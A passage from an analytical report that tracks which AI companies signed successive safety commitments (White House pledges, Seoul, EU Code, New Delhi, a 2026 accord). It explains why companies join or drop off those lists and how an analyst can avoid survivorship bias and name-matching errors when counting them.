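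| Apple | July 2024 | No | No | No | No |

Survival here means the share of an earlier group that appears on a later list.

| Later list | First seven (July 2023) | Next eight (September 2023) | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 7 (100%) | 3 (38%) | 10 (63%) |
| EU Code | 5 (71%) | 2 (25%) | 7 (44%) |
| New Delhi | 6 (86%) | 1 (13%) | 7 (44%) |
| 2026 accord | 4 (57%) | 1 (13%) | 5 (31%) |

The first seven companies to sign the White House pledges made 22 of a possible 28 appearances on the four later lists, or 79%. The next eight made seven of a possible 32, or 22%. Six companies, including Apple, signed the White House pledges but none of the later texts.

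The names on the lists changed more than the totals. The White House list had seven names in July 2023 and the accord had six in September 2026. Of the nine names that appear on at least one list, only four are on both, an overlap of 44%.

Inflection accounts for three of the first group's six absences, and Meta, Amazon and Microsoft account for one each. The absences have different causes, and only Inflection's have much to do with changes in the industry.

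### Companies that stopped training large models

Inflection is the clearest case of a company that left the frontier. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses. Two months later it signed the Seoul commitments.

Similarly, 01.AI joined the Seoul list in February 2025, though the press had reported by January that it was giving up on the largest models. Aleph Alpha, a German company, shifted in 2024 from competing on language models to software that helps governments and businesses use AI, then signed the EU Code in 2025. It still trains small models but isn't known to have trained one near 10^25 FLOP, so its change of direction doesn't affect a count of frontier developers.

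All three companies signed after they had begun to change course, so the date of a signature is not good evidence that a company was training large models at the time. They may still have hoped to return to training large models, or thought that signing would require little of them.

The Seoul list has no procedure for removing a company, so it doesn't reflect departures like these, and Inflection and 01.AI look as active on it as OpenAI. Aleph Alpha is still on the EU Code's list, although the Code allows signatories to withdraw.

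Inflection is missing from the three later texts, which fits its exit. But an analyst couldn't have inferred the exit from the lists alone, because Apple is also missing from all three and still trains its own models.

### New companies and new hosts

01.AI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI all started in 2023, so the White House could hardly have included them that July. xAI had announced itself only days before. Its later appearance on the Seoul list reflected a real change in the industry, because a company that hadn't existed a year or so earlier was training models near the largest scale.

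Most of the other new names at Seoul weren't new companies. Ten of the 20 signatories hadn't signed the White House pledges, and eight of those ten are based outside the United States. The White House had mostly approached American companies. Samsung and Naver had been in business for decades, and probably joined at Seoul because South Korea co-hosted the summit. Similarly, the four Indian signatories at New Delhi probably reflect whom the Indian government wanted to include.

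The date a company began training large models usually shows why it was added to a later list. If it began after the earlier list came out, its addition reflects a change in the industry. If it was already training them, or never has, the organisers probably just included a broader range of companies. xAI is in the first group and Samsung is in the second. Mistral is harder to classify because it was new in 2023, but the White House might have left it out anyway because it is French.

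The next American list may also depend on invitations. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to prepare a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. In August the White House planned to brief selected companies on it and wouldn't comment on whether it would publish the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies that weren't at the briefing could have had to decide whether to opt in without reading the framework. If a list of participants is published, a company might be missing only because it wasn't invited.

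### Abandoned texts and refused terms

Nobody now maintains the list of companies that made the 2023 White House pledges, so nobody would add a new signatory or record that one had left. The administration that collected the pledges left office in January 2025, and the fact sheets are on an archived website that the government labels "frozen in time." The July signatories said they intended the pledges to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Congress hasn't passed a law that does, so all 16 companies are arguably still bound.

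When a government loses interest in a pledge, its list of signatories stops growing even if the industry keeps growing. The White House list has had 16 names since July 2024, but that number is not evidence of how many companies began training large models in 2025.

A refusal to sign can also look like a departure. Meta is on every list here except the EU Code, including the two that came after it. When a company misses one list and returns on the next, it usually disliked the terms or the organisers didn't ask it to sign. Meta's reason is public. It's too early to tell whether Amazon and Microsoft will return, because the accord they didn't sign is the latest text.

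The documents also commit signatories to such different things that signing one is weak evidence of willingness to sign another. Cohere promised in New Delhi to test its models in more languages, which suits a company that sells multilingual models. If it was asked to sign the accord, it might have found the outside auditor and board committee a heavier burden.

### Dating and correcting a list

An analyst should record the date of each copy of a list as well as the date of the pledge. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, for example, dates from September 2024 and has only the original 16 names. A study of what companies did in 2024 should use those 16, and a study of 2026 should start from the later list of 20.

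The next step is to record each company's activity separately from its signature, in a table with the date it signed, the date of its latest large model, and any public statement that it had stopped training large models. Deleting inactive companies would be simpler, but it would introduce survivorship bias into figures for earlier years. Inflection, for example, had trained a model at about 10^25 FLOP and had no safety framework. If an analyst in 2026 removed it and then calculated what share of frontier developers had a framework in early 2024, the industry would look more careful than it was.

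For a count as of 2026, removing Inflection and 01.AI from the Seoul list leaves 18 companies. Eight of them (44%) are on the compute-based list, compared with nine of 20 (45%) before the removal, because only one of the two removed companies was on that list. The removal matters more to the researcher who wanted to know what share of frontier developers have a safety framework. Neither company published one, so her figure rises from 60% to 67%.

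Names need checking too. Zhipu now also goes by Z.ai, and Epoch AI calls xAI SpaceXAI. If two lists use different names for the same company, exact matching would count one departure and one arrival. Individuals signed the accord, which makes it slightly harder to match signatures to companies, since Elon Musk runs several.

A comparison over time should include only companies that could have appeared on both lists. All six signatories of the accord are American, while nine of the 20 companies on Seoul's list are based outside the United States. Among American companies, the number fell from 11 to six, or 45%, compared with 70% for the full lists. The five missing from the accord are Amazon, IBM, Inflection, Magic and Microsoft. Of these, only Inflection is clearly known to have given up on the largest models.
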